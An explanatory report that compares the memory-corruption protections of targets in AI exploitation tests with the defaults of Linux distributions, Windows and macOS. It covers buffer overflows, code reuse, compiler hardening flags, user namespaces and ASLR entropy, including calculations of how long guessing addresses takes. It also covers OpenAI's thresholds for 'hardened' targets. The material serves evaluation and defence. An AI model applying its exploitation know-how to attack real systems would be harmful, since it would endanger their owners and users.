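# How AI exploitation test targets compare with the default protections of deployed operating systems

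## What it means for a target to be protected

An exploitation test measures whether an AI system can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The evaluator sets up a flawed program as the target, the AI system writes and runs code against it, and the evaluator checks whether the attack worked. In ExploitGym, one of these tests, the evaluator specifies the vulnerability that the model must exploit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) gives ExploitGym scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, and 32.1% for its predecessor.

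A model's score on an exploitation test depends on the target as well as on the model. Linux, Windows, Android and Apple's systems all come with protections that make flaws harder to exploit, and the evaluator decides which ones the test target has. An attack that takes over an unprotected program may only crash the same program on an up-to-date laptop. To judge from a score how a model would do against real computers, readers therefore need to know which protections the target had and which ones real computers have.

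### From a memory error to running code

The relevant protections guard against attacks on memory errors, which occur mostly in programs written in C and C++. These languages let a program write to memory directly and rely on the programmer to keep every write within bounds, which programmers often fail to do. The *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, cites Microsoft's finding that 70% of its security defects from 2006 to 2018 were memory safety failures, and a similar share for Google's Chrome browser. It also cites a rough estimate of $2.4 trillion for rewriting the world's C and C++ code in safer languages, so these flaws will be around for a long time.

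According to *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017), memory corruption typically occurs when a program unintentionally overwrites a memory location. The standard example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a reserved space than the space can hold.

Suppose a function reserves 64 bytes for a user's name and copies in data from the network without checking its length. The reserved space is on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the return address, the location the processor returns to when the function finishes. If someone sends an 80-byte name, the first 64 bytes fill the reserved space and the other 16 overwrite the memory after it. In the simplest layout on a 64-bit machine, that memory holds a saved bookkeeping value followed by the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to an address the sender chose.

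A return address is one kind of code pointer, a stored value that determines which instructions run next. Another is a function pointer, which a program uses to call a function it selects while running. *Chameleon* (2026), a paper on recovering vehicles and other physical systems from memory-corruption attacks, calls return addresses the "backward edge" and function pointers the "forward edge", the field's usual names. The distinction is useful because some protections cover only one of them.

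An attacker who controls a code pointer still needs useful code to point it at. In code injection, the attacker sends machine instructions as part of the input and points to them. In code reuse, the attacker runs pieces of the program's existing code in a new order. These pieces can be whole library functions, which limits the attacker to what those functions do, or very short instruction sequences called gadgets. With enough gadgets, an attacker can build almost any behaviour.

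Most corrupted pointers simply crash the program. OpenSSF describes the principal purpose of protections as stopping an attacker from turning a memory error into code execution. It accepts that the application may still crash, since a crash is better than a compromised system. A test that counts a crash as success therefore measures something different from a test that requires the AI system to run code of its choice, and protections will mostly affect the score on the second.

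Some attacks corrupt memory without changing any code pointers. An attacker might overwrite the variable that records whether a user is an administrator, so that the program follows its normal path but treats the user as one. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a review of these attacks, concludes that they can bypass non-executable memory, address randomization and checks on where a program may jump. Defenses against hijacked code pointers therefore do not protect against all memory corruption.

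### Three basic protections

Non-executable memory defends against code injection. The system marks each region of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so outside input is stored in a region from which the processor will not run instructions. On Windows, this protection is called Data Execution Prevention. It requires a processor that can distinguish the two kinds of region. It does not stop code reuse, because the reused code is already in memory marked executable.

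To reuse a program's existing code, an attacker must know where that code is in memory. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes this harder by loading the program's memory regions at addresses that vary from run to run. An address that was right on the attacker's own machine is then wrong on the victim's, and the hijacked program most likely crashes. ASLR randomizes the addresses of libraries, but it randomizes the main program's address only if the developer built that program as a position-independent executable (PIE). ASLR also depends on secrecy, so it protects less when a second flaw reveals an address or when there are few enough possible positions to guess.

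Stack canaries act earlier, before the program uses the corrupted return address. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, adds instructions that place a secret value between a function's local variables and its return address. An overflow that runs from the variables into the return address must also overwrite the secret. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how the function compares the stored value with the original just before returning and ends the program if they differ.

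An attacker who learns a canary's secret value can write it back unchanged. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (2019) lists memory disclosure and brute-force guessing as the weaknesses of canaries, while noting that all major operating systems use them. A canary can also detect only overflows that overwrite it. Some flaws let an attacker write to an arbitrary address, and so change a return address without altering the canary. Canaries also do not protect function pointers stored elsewhere in memory.

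The protections are much more effective together than separately. If non-executable memory is the only protection, an attacker can switch to code reuse. ASLR alone hides the location of existing code, but an attacker who can find their injected code can run that instead. With both protections on and a canary in the vulnerable function, an attacker usually needs a second flaw or a lucky guess to gain anything from a plain buffer overflow. Turning off one protection in a test may therefore make the task easier by more than that protection would make it harder on its own.

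### Supported, built in, on by default, enforced

When people say that a system "has" ASLR or canaries, they may mean that the hardware supports the protection, that the developer built it into the program, that the operating system enables it by default, or that the system is enforcing it on the running process. A protection is enabled by default if it is on after a normal installation with no change by the owner, but it affects an attacker only if the system is enforcing it on the process under attack.

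In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a current Linux distribution on a standard server. It got one of its programs years ago, already compiled, from a supplier whose compiler added no canaries. An engineer debugging that program has turned ASLR off because fixed addresses make the work easier.

| Protection | Hardware supports it | Built into this program | On by default in this distribution | Enforced on this process |
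|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ASLR | No special feature needed | Yes | Yes | No, the engineer turned it off |
| Stack canaries | No special feature needed | No | Yes, in the distribution's own packages | No |

This process has one protection, not the three that a reader of the distribution's documentation would expect. The same program would lose even that one on a cheap device whose processor cannot separate executable memory from data. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* notes that every current application-grade processor with a memory management unit can separate the two, but processors for simple devices may not be able to.

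Because of how they work, some protections are more likely than others to be built into a program but not enforced when it runs. OpenSSF divides the compiler options that provide run-time protection into two types. The first type, which includes canaries, adds checks to the program itself, so a program built with canaries will generally run with them. The second type only makes the program compatible with a protection that the operating system enforces, as PIE does for ASLR. A program built with PIE can still run without ASLR if somebody has changed a system setting.

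OpenSSF warns that adding hardening to executables after they are distributed can be impossible, and that most hardening options affect only the code compiled with them. A single process may therefore contain a program's own well-protected code alongside an old pre-built library with no stack canaries.

### The hardening profile

A hardening profile lists the protections enforced on a target and the strength of each, since almost no protection is simply on or off. A compiler may put canaries in every function or, to save time, only in those that meet a rule of thumb for being vulnerable, such as having an array on the stack. ASLR may move every memory region or leave the main program in place, and the number of possible positions varies. Relocation read-only (RELRO), which write-protects a program's tables of library addresses, has a partial and a full version. Two targets can therefore have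 all of these protections and still differ a great deal in how hard they are to attack.

*Shining Light On Shadow Stacks* (2018) shows that a usable statement of test conditions can be short. The paper studies shadow stacks, which keep a protected second copy of each return address. It assumes an attacker who can read and write memory at will, with non-executable memory and ASLR in force, and it switches canaries off on the ground that they are strictly weaker than shadow stacks. Readers who disagree with that choice still know exactly what the results apply to. The paper also shows that turning a protection off can be sound experimental practice. Evaluators of AI systems often have similar reasons for doing so. A baseline run with standard protections off can isolate one skill, and a run of the same task with them on then shows how much of the success remains.

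Three different things can have a profile, and confusing them causes most of the trouble in comparing tests with the real world.

The first is an operating system's default. Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, lists ASLR, non-executable memory and default compiler flags among its process and memory protections. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* reports that, as of 2023, Linux distributions enabled ASLR and made the stack and other data non-executable by default. A default applies to a fresh installation and the packages that come with it.

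Machines in use differ from the default configuration. Their owners install third-party programs, keep old versions, change settings for speed or convenience, and run devices that never had the default. It makes sense to sort these machines into target populations, which are classes of deployed systems with roughly the same hardening profile, because a single "typical computer" would describe hardly any of them.

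A test target has whatever protections the evaluator gave it, intentionally or not. According to OpenSSF, the standard release of GCC, the most common compiler on Linux, turns on no security hardening by default. Linux distributions ship their own versions with varying defaults. An evaluator who compiles a flawed program with the standard release can therefore end up with a weaker target than the distribution's package of the same program.

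### Why "hardened" needs a definition

AI companies refer to protected targets in their safety rules. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two levels of cybersecurity capability at which the company must add safeguards. A model reaches High if it automates entire operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

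Whether a target counts as "hardened" can affect a model's rating, which determines what OpenAI must do. A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. For a Critical rating, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. The table of thresholds doesn't list the protections that would make a target hardened or reasonably hardened, so whoever assesses the model has to decide.

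OpenAI has been making that judgement in practice. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies a model, it placed the models below Critical, partly because two of them, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A month later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI restated the Critical definition, including its references to hardened systems, and said it could not rule out that level for its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had begun to revise the framework. The Critical level remained in use, and by November OpenAI was classifying GPT-6 Cyber at that level.

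Tests of AI exploitation differ in the protections their targets have. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes ExploitBench, which is built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, as harder than ExploitGym and cites its additional protections, including a sandbox around the engine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, which were grouped by predicted difficulty, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Difficulty depends on protections, but also on how obscure the flaw is and how large the program is, so a higher total could come from progress on any of these. Whether Astra's gain is progress against hardened targets depends on which protections were enabled on the systems that it solved and Sol did not.

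## How Linux distributions compile their programs

Whoever compiles a Linux program determines much of its protection against exploitation, usually by accepting someone else's defaults. Most programs on a Linux machine come from its distribution, a project such as Ubuntu, Debian or Fedora that compiles thousands of programs and ships them as packages. Evaluators who compile test targets use different tools, and the resulting protections often differ from the distribution's.

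Three tools turn source code into a running process. The compiler translates each source file into machine code. The linker joins the pieces into one program and records which libraries it needs. When the program starts, the loader places it and its libraries in memory and fills in the addresses that connect them. Each protection depends on at least one of these tools.

### What the compiler adds

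Compiler options for stack canaries differ in which functions they cover. GCC's original option, `-fstack-protector`, covers functions that hold a character array above a size threshold, which is eight bytes in the standard release. Ubuntu lowered the threshold to four bytes in 2010, according to the Ubuntu Wiki's *CompilerFlags*. The newer `-fstack-protector-strong` also covers functions that hold other kinds of array or take the address of a local variable. `-fstack-protector-all` covers every function but slows programs down, and the large distributions now use the strong variant.

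FORTIFY_SOURCE acts earlier, during copying. Some functions in C's standard library copy text until the text ends, whatever the size of the destination. The compiler often knows that size, and with FORTIFY_SOURCE it substitutes a version of the function that ends the program if the copy would exceed it. Level 2 sets tighter limits than level 1, for example on one field inside a larger structure, and blocks a class of attacks on text-formatting functions. Level 3 extends the checks to memory whose size the program calculates while running. All levels require compiler optimisation (`-O1` or higher).

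Stack-clash protection addresses a rarer problem. The stack grows as functions reserve space, and the system leaves an inaccessible gap between it and other memory. A function that reserves a very large space in one step can jump over the gap, so that its variables overlap the memory beyond. To prevent this, the compiler adds instructions that touch each page of the new space in turn, so an oversized request hits the gap and the program crashes.

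PIE and RELRO depend on the linker and the loader as well.

### PIE and RELRO

To build a position-independent executable, the compiler produces code that works at any address and the linker marks the program as position-independent. If ASLR is on, the loader can then place the program at a new address each time it starts. Libraries have long been built to run at any address because many programs share them.

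Distributions took years to make PIE universal because it slows programs on processors with few registers (small, fast storage slots). Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags* reports a 5–10% slowdown on 32-bit x86. The slowdown is much smaller on 64-bit machines. Ubuntu made PIE the default on the main 64-bit architectures in 2016 and on all architectures in 2017.

RELRO protects the global offset table, where a program looks up the addresses of library functions such as `printf`. The program needs this table because those addresses aren't fixed in advance. An attacker who can overwrite a function's entry can redirect the program's next call to it.

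By default, the loader looks up each function's address the first time a Linux program calls that function, so the part of the global offset table that holds these addresses must stay writable while the program runs. Partial RELRO write-protects only the entries that the loader fills in at start-up. Full RELRO adds immediate binding, which makes the loader look up every function before the program starts, so it can then write-protect the whole table.

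Immediate binding takes time at start-up. Fedora lists significantly slower start-up among the possible regressions from its decision to harden all packages. According to the Debian Wiki, very large applications lose some start-up speed, but this shouldn't matter for background services, which start once and run for months.

### Current defaults

The table below gives the defaults for official packages, with the year of adoption where the sources give one. The Ubuntu column describes version 26.04, which ships with GCC 15.2 according to ServeTheHome. The Debian column follows *dpkg-buildflags(1)*, the manual for the tool that sets compiler options for Debian's package builds, as of August 2026. The Fedora, Arch and Alpine columns come from *Default compiler hardening flags used to build packages for Linux distributions*, a community-maintained comparison whose latest dated entries are from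 2024, so any of the three may have tightened its settings since.

| Protection | Ubuntu 26.04 | Debian (August 2026) | Fedora | Arch | Alpine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Yes (2016) | Yes | Yes (2015) | Yes (2017) | Yes (2008) |
| RELRO | Full for programs (2016), partial for libraries | Partial, full if the maintainer asks | Full (2015) | Full (2017) | Full |
| FORTIFY_SOURCE | Level 3 (2024) | Level 2 | Level 3 (2023) | Level 3 (2024) | Level 2 |
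| Stack protector | Strong (2014) | Strong | Strong | Strong (2014) | Strong |
| Stack-clash protection | Yes (2019) | Yes (2023) | Yes (2018) | Yes (2021) | Yes (2023) |
| C++ library assertions | No | No | Yes (2018) | Yes (2021) | Yes (2023) |

The last row covers run-time checks in the C++ standard library, such as whether an index is within a list's bounds. All five distributions also mark the stack non-executable. All except Alpine build x86 packages with `-fcf-protection`, which adds support for processor checks that the system may not enforce.

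The five distributions have largely converged on the same compiler protections. A current package from any of them has PIE, strong canaries, stack-clash protection and at least partial RELRO, so a test target without those does not resemble their current packages. The distributions differ mainly in their FORTIFY_SOURCE level and in RELRO.

Individual packages can depart from the defaults because some programs break under them. According to the Ubuntu Wiki, the developers of Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux, turned FORTIFY_SOURCE off because it produced too many false alarms, and the small compiler tcc needed canaries off for its tests to pass. The tool `hardening-check` shows which protections a given program file contains. It can report "no" for canaries even in a program built with the canary option on, if no function in it had an array to protect.

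### Does Debian give full RELRO?

Debian packages get partial RELRO by default, because immediate binding is off unless the maintainer asks for it. *dpkg-buildflags(1)* lists the `relro` setting as enabled by default and `bindnow`, the setting for immediate binding, as disabled. The manual that came with Debian 7, released in 2013, listed the same defaults.

The community comparison appears to contradict this because its RELRO row has an unqualified "yes" for Debian. That row combines the two linker options, and its evidence for Debian is a patch in the GCC package that Debian and Ubuntu share. Debian's build rules for GCC 15 turn on the RELRO and immediate-binding defaults only when the package is built for Ubuntu, so the patch is poor evidence about Debian itself.

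A maintainer can get full RELRO by adding one line to a package's build file. The Debian Wiki recommends this for programs that handle untrusted data, such as network services, or run with elevated privileges. Its sample `hardening-check` report on the OpenSSH server, which accepts remote logins, shows immediate binding enabled. The programs an outside attacker most wants to reach may therefore be better protected than Debian's default provides, but only where a maintainer has enabled the protection.

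Esler (2024) reported in *Full RELRO dependent on PIE* that Ubuntu's compiler enables immediate binding only when it links a position-independent program, so shared libraries get partial RELRO. A process can therefore have a fully protected global offset table for its main program but partly writable ones for its libraries.

### Patched compilers and packaging flags

Ubuntu and Debian set their package defaults in different ways, and this matters more to evaluators than the differences in the table. In 2006 Ubuntu's developers patched the compiler to apply most hardening options to everything it compiled. Kees Cook (2014) recounts in *compiler hardening in Ubuntu and Debian* that he could not convince Debian to do the same. Debian chose instead to pass the options to the compiler during package builds.

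Cook objected that people who compile software without the packaging tools, on any system but Ubuntu, miss out on the protections. His examples were a system administrator trying the latest version of the web server nginx and a company like Valve building games for distribution. An evaluator who writes a flawed C program and compiles it is in the same position as the administrator.

Cook also measured how many packages each approach had hardened. He counted a package as hardened if it had RELRO, because almost every compiled program built with the hardening options has it. In February 2014, 91.5% of Ubuntu's archive had some hardening, against 55.2% of Debian's, where maintainers still had to move their packages one by one to build tools that supported the options. Few people install the whole archive, so he also compared fresh installations of the latest stable releases and found 99% for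 Ubuntu and 74% for Debian. These figures are twelve years old and don't measure the strength of each protection.

The division he described still holds, except that the compiler now applies PIE by default on both distributions. In 2014 neither applied it by default, and maintainers had to request it. The shared GCC 15 rules have an Ubuntu branch that turns on FORTIFY_SOURCE level 3, RELRO, immediate binding and stack-clash protection, and a Debian branch that is empty. Debian's *rules.defs* file makes stack canaries a compiler default on derivatives such as Ubuntu but not on Debian. According to the changelog of Ubuntu (2025), the GCC 15 package for version 26.04 is merged from Debian's and differs only in using upstream sources, so the shared rules describe the compiler that Ubuntu's users have now.

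Starting with version 25.10, Ubuntu's branch also defines a setting called `INIT_ZERO_ALL`. Its name suggests that the compiler fills a function's variables with zeros before use, which would stop a program from leaking or acting on data an earlier function left in memory.

Fedora has also relied on package-build flags. In *Ensure PIE across all arches for mass rebuild with --enable-default-pie*, Robinson (2017) asked for PIE to become a compiler default there. Florian Weimer, a developer at Red Hat, replied that Fedora's way of injecting the flags was a "major usability issue compared to Debian". He wanted one system-wide change covering all the hardening options, but thought it was too late in that release cycle. The community comparison warns against assuming that a distribution's compiler applies its package flags by default, and in some cases Ubuntu's does not either. For example, Ubuntu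 builds its Arm packages with a branch-protection option that users compiling by hand have to request.

### GCC's combined option

GCC has offered a remedy since version 14: a single option, `-fhardened`, that turns on a list of protections chosen by GCC's own developers. A request on Ubuntu's bug tracker from September 2024, Launchpad's *Please add -fhardened to default build flags*, sets out the list:

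- FORTIFY_SOURCE at level 3, or level 2 with older system libraries
- assertions in the C++ library
- PIE and full RELRO
- strong stack canaries and stack-clash protection
- the filling of uninitialised variables with a fixed pattern
- on x86, support for control-flow checks

If the developer has already specified a weaker setting for one of these, `-fhardened` leaves it alone.

The person who filed the request on Launchpad argued that the option would spread the work of adopting new protections across distributions. The first distribution to adopt a protection has to rebuild its whole archive and deal with every package that breaks, which discourages anyone from going first. If all distributions followed GCC's list, they would meet the same failures at about the same time and could share the repairs. The requester added that the option would also bring the C++ assertions to Ubuntu and correct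 its handling of RELRO in libraries.

Of the Linux distributions in the community comparison, only Wolfi, which the security company Chainguard makes for use in containers, is listed as using `-fhardened`. Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and Arch are listed as not using it. Most of them already compile their packages with nearly all the protections it turns on, so the option would mainly help people who compile programs by hand, and only if they know to use it.

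### One program, four builds

Suppose a developer has a small C program that reads a name from its command line and prints a greeting, with the 64-byte name overflow from the earlier example. The developer compiles it by hand on Ubuntu 26.04 and on Debian with GCC 15, using ordinary optimisation (`-O2`) and no security options, and then builds it as a package on each system.

| Build | PIE | Stack canary | FORTIFY_SOURCE | RELRO | Stack-clash protection |
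|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, by hand | Yes | Strong | Level 3 | Full | Yes |
| Ubuntu, packaging tools | Yes | Strong | Level 3 | Full | Yes |
| Debian, by hand | Yes | None | None | Partial at most | No |
| Debian, packaging tools | Yes | Strong | Level 2 | Partial | Yes |

RELRO for the hand-built Debian program is "partial at most" because the compiler passes no RELRO option to the linker, though the linker may add partial RELRO by default. All four programs have a non-executable stack.

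The Debian Wiki shows how these differences affect an attack by running a similar program with a 100-letter argument. Without protections, the program printed its greeting and then crashed on a corrupted address. With FORTIFY_SOURCE on, it stopped with a buffer overflow message before printing anything. With FORTIFY_SOURCE off and canaries on, it printed the greeting and then stopped when the canary check failed. Either protection alone would prevent this overflow from hijacking the return address, unless, in the case of canaries, the attacker could learn the canary's value. The hand-built Debian program has neither, so the corrupted return address takes effect, and the attacker still has to find a useful address to put there.

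If the developer compiles without optimisation, as people often do to make debugging easier, the Ubuntu build loses FORTIFY_SOURCE too, but it keeps the canary.

Ubuntu's compiler also refuses to compile some flawed programs. A program has a format string vulnerability if it passes outside input to `printf` as the formatting template instead of as text to print. Since version 13.04, Ubuntu's compiler has treated the most obvious form of this flaw as an error. Debian makes the same check when it builds packages, but its compiler does not make it by default. An evaluator who wants a target with this flaw therefore has to turn off the check on Ubuntu, but can compile the target on Debian with the default settings.

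### Targets compiled in container images

Evaluators often put test targets in containers, which are isolated environments that hold a program together with the files it needs. They build the container's contents, called an image, from a recipe that typically starts with a distribution's base image, installs a compiler and compiles the flawed program. This is a build by hand, so a recipe that starts from Ubuntu 26.04 gives the result in the first row of the table above, and one that starts from Debian gives the result in the third. The two recipes may differ by a single line, and the evaluator has not turned off any protections in either.

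A recipe that uses the standard GCC release instead of a distribution's compiler removes even more protections. OpenSSF notes that this release applies no hardening by default, so the program also loses PIE and its code sits at a fixed address. An AI system could then succeed with a code-reuse attack that would fail against the Debian build because it lacked an address.

Unless the recipe also compiles the libraries in the image, they come as prebuilt packages with the distribution's full set of options. The target is then a weakly protected main program that calls a well-protected C library.

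An evaluator who wants a target with the distribution's normal protections can install the official package, if a vulnerable version is still available. Distributions replace vulnerable versions once a fix exists, so tests based on known flaws often require compiling old source code. In that case the evaluator can get Debian's packaging options from `dpkg-buildflags` and pass them to the build, but some can still be lost. According to the Debian Wiki, CMake, a widely used build tool, silently ignores the variable that contains the FORTIFY_SOURCE option, and Debian had to add a workaround to its packaging tools. Running `hardening-check` on the compiled program is therefore a more reliable way to check its protections than reading the build instructions.

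### User namespaces

Some settings that matter to an attacker belong to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and compiler options don't affect them. For example, distributions differ on whether ordinary users may create user namespaces, and at least one AI benchmark varies this setting too. A user namespace is an isolated environment in which a user without special rights can act as administrator. Browsers use namespaces to confine web pages, and container software uses them to run without administrator rights on the machine.

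Unprivileged namespaces let a user act as an administrator inside the namespace and reach kernel code that is normally closed to ordinary users, such as the code that configures network filtering. A flaw in that code, which otherwise only an administrator could trigger, then lets any local user attack the kernel. Turning off unprivileged namespaces blocks this route but doesn't fix the flaw.

Debian has let ordinary users create namespaces by default since version 11, released in 2021, and Fedora also allows it. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has used AppArmor, a system that restricts what individual programs may do, to withhold administrative powers inside a new namespace unless the program has a profile that permits them. Browsers with such a profile still work, but an attacker's program without one gains little from creating a namespace.

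A kernel test that allows unprivileged namespaces therefore matches the default on Debian and Fedora but is more permissive than current Ubuntu. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a target in a Debian image on an Ubuntu host is subject to Ubuntu's restriction. The evaluator needs to report the host's configuration for this setting as well as the image's.

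## How many addresses an attacker must guess

Even if a program is built with PIE and run with ASLR on, an attacker may have only a few hundred possible positions to guess among. The usual measure of ASLR's strength is entropy, the number of random bits in an address. With n random bits, a memory region can start at any of 2ⁿ positions.

If all positions are equally likely, one guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the system also draws a new layout before every try, the chance of at least one correct guess in k tries is

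1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ

because each try fails with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the attacker gets nothing only if all k fail. On average the attacker needs 2ⁿ tries.

By default, Linux randomizes library addresses in 32-bit programs with 8 bits, which gives 256 possible positions. One guess succeeds 0.4% of the time. An attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 177 tries and a 63% chance within 256.

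### Layouts that persist

If the layout stays the same between tries, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess. The chance of success after k tries is then k/2ⁿ, which reaches 100% at 256 tries for the 32-bit library, and the average number of tries falls to about half of 2ⁿ. Redrawing the layout after each try therefore only doubles the average, the same as adding one bit. A persistent layout can also let an attacker confirm an address one piece at a time, which takes far fewer tries than guessing it whole.

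Linux picks a new random memory layout each time a program starts, but a process that forks, or copies itself, passes its layout on to the copy. Many network services fork a new copy to handle each connection. A wrong guess crashes only that copy, and the next one has the same layout.

The table gives the average number of tries for the values that current Linux systems use. The times assume a new layout for each try and 300 tries a second, the reference rate in *The Illusion of Randomness* by Binosi and colleagues (2024). They saw between 30 and 500 tries a second on one core of consumer hardware. The rate over a network is harder to predict.

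| Target | Random bits | Average tries, new layout each time | Average tries, same layout | Time at 300 tries a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in a 32-bit program, standard setting | 8 | 256 | 128 | 1 second |
| Library in a 32-bit program, maximum setting | 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 | 4 minutes |
| Large 64-bit library, standard setting | 19 | 524,288 | 262,144 | 29 minutes |
| Large 64-bit library, maximum setting | 23 | 8.4 million | 4.2 million | 8 hours |
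| Small 64-bit library, standard setting | 28 | 268 million | 134 million | 10 days |
| Small 64-bit library, maximum setting | 32 | 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 166 days |

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system a two-hour limit and a target that restarts after every crash. At 300 tries a second, the system can make 2.16 million guesses. Its chance of guessing the right address is 98% if the address has 19 random bits and 0.8% if it has 28. If the target doesn't restart after a crash, the system gets one guess, and even 8 random bits will usually stop it.

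### Measured values

Binosi and colleagues wrote a program that records about 60 addresses from its own memory, and ran it millions of times on Linux, Windows 11 and macOS. Windows and macOS place some regions only when the machine boots, so the team also sampled those systems across thousands of restarts. The 32-bit column comes from *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch* (Dormann, 2024), which reports a similar but much smaller test on a 32-bit Debian system. The kernel row is calculated from the range of addresses that Linux allows on 64-bit x86. A dash means that neither study measured the value.

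| Region | Linux 6.4, 64-bit | Linux 6.11, 32-bit | Windows 11 | macOS 13 on Apple's M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | 28.8 | 8 | 17.0, drawn at boot | 11.6 |
| Libraries | 28.9, or 19.0 if over 2 MB | 9 | 19.0, drawn at boot | 15.6, drawn at boot |
| Stack | 30.8 | 12 | 28.2 | 12.0 |
| Heap | 28.9 | 14 | 23–31 | 3–13 |
| Kernel code | At most 9, drawn at boot | – | – | – |

The heap is the region from which a program requests memory while it runs. Its entropy depends on the size of the request, so the Windows and macOS cells show a range.

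Windows randomizes the addresses of data well but those of code much less, and attackers who reuse code need code addresses. At 300 tries a second, trying every possibility takes about seven minutes for the 17 bits of randomness in Windows code addresses and about ten seconds for a program's 11.6 bits on macOS. On either system, an attacker gets that many tries only if the program restarts after each crash.

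Randomizing the layout only at boot also weakens these systems against an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Until the next restart, a library has the same address in every process that loads it, so the attacker can look up the address in their own process. The 19 bits for Windows libraries therefore protect against remote attackers but hardly at all against local ones. An AI test of privilege escalation involves a local attack, because the AI starts with an ordinary user account.

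The figures are estimates. Linux is set to randomize 28 bits of a library's address, so the measured 28.9 is slightly too high. Binosi and colleagues aimed to keep their method's bias under 5%, and a bias within that limit is enough to explain the gap. Barzasi's thesis *The Illusion of Randomness* (2023), an earlier version of the same research, gives 27.4. For macOS libraries, the 2024 paper gives 15.6 bits in its table of results and 12.2 in its text. The higher figure is more plausible, because 16 bits of the address changed between restarts and the paper's closing discussion gives a range that ends at 15.5. The 12.2 also appears in the thesis and may be left over from it.

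Entropy can also overstate the protection when some positions are more likely than others. Claude Shannon's general definition accounts for unequal probabilities by summing −p log₂ p over all positions, where p is each position's probability. But an attacker who tries the most likely positions first does better than the average that the entropy implies. Linux spreads its addresses evenly, while Windows favours the middle of the range for heap memory. On the M1, up to 14% of certain heap blocks fell within one hundredth of their range.

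Binosi and colleagues did not measure Android because manufacturers customize it and can choose the page size, so results from one device may not hold for another. Barzasi tested Android 13 and concluded that Android often randomizes program code and libraries inadequately. One reason is that every Android app starts as a copy of a single process, Zygote, which has already loaded most of the shared libraries. Different apps therefore probably have those libraries at the same addresses until the phone restarts. Android's heap is less predictable because its allocator picks a random block within a page, which randomizes address bits that desktop systems leave fixed.

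Neither work covers iOS. iPhones use the same page size as Apple's M1 computers, but page size sets only an upper limit on entropy, so the macOS figures are a poor substitute for iOS measurements.

### What lowers the number of bits

A memory region must start at the beginning of a page, so with 4 KB pages the last 12 bits of its starting address are always zero. Programs on ordinary 64-bit x86 machines can use 47 address bits, which leaves at most 35 to randomize. The M1's 16 KB pages fix two more bits at zero. The larger pages don't account for the low figures on macOS, where Binosi and colleagues found that possible positions were 1 to 4 MB apart.

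Linux lost entropy in a similar way when its developers improved performance. Processors can handle memory faster in "huge pages" of 2 MB, but these must start at a multiple of 2 MB, so the last 21 bits of the address are zero instead of the last 12. Since version 5.18, the kernel has aligned files of 2 MB or more this way on the most common Linux filesystems. *ASLRn't*, a blog post by zolutal, showed the effect on an Ubuntu 22.04 machine with a 2.2 MB C library, which nearly every program loads. The library's address had lost 9 of its 28 random bits. In a 32-bit program, where the address previously had only 8 random bits, it was the same on every run.

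Binosi and colleagues attribute the loss to folios, a kernel structure that groups pages together. The kernel's developers instead support zolutal's account. Aquini, a Red Hat engineer who wrote a patch to compensate for the loss, traced it to the alignment that huge pages require.

People who have studied the change disagree about how serious it is on 64-bit systems. zolutal calls 19 bits "still a good amount", and Dormann says that about 20 may be fine. Binosi and colleagues call it a significant security risk and tested it with a 2021 flaw in `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. Their attack, which had to guess the C library's address, took 33 minutes on average over 500 runs, and about 4 minutes with eight copies running in parallel. The attacker was a local user who could start `sudo` as often as necessary. Guessing 19 bits would be much harder against a remote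 service that restarts slowly or whose owner notices half a million crashes.

Other causes affect fewer programs:

- **Old build tools.** Krause (2024), in *Toolchain Necromancy*, found that for many years the standard Linux linker gave 64-bit programs 2 MB alignment by default. Kernels ignored this until version 5.10, so an old program can become easier to attack when its owner upgrades the system around it. He found affected files in Slack, VMware Workstation and a few of Debian's own packages.
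- **32-bit programs.** Linux uses as few as 8 bits for them because there is little address space to divide. According to Cashman, a Google engineer who made the number adjustable, the low value avoids splitting that space in a way that prevents large allocations.
- **Repeated data.** An attacker who can fill many pages with copies of the same data only has to hit one of them. Binosi and colleagues estimate that this gave attackers a 1 in 4,096 chance per try against Looney Tunables, a 2023 flaw in the Linux loader. At their reference rate, that means success within about 14 seconds.

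Large alignment can affect AI tests because an evaluator who needs an old vulnerable program may compile it in a container image of an old distribution. Krause's survey shows that Debian's linker produced this alignment through Debian 9, released in 2017. A position-independent program compiled in a Debian 9 image and run on a current kernel therefore has about 19 random bits, even with ASLR fully on.

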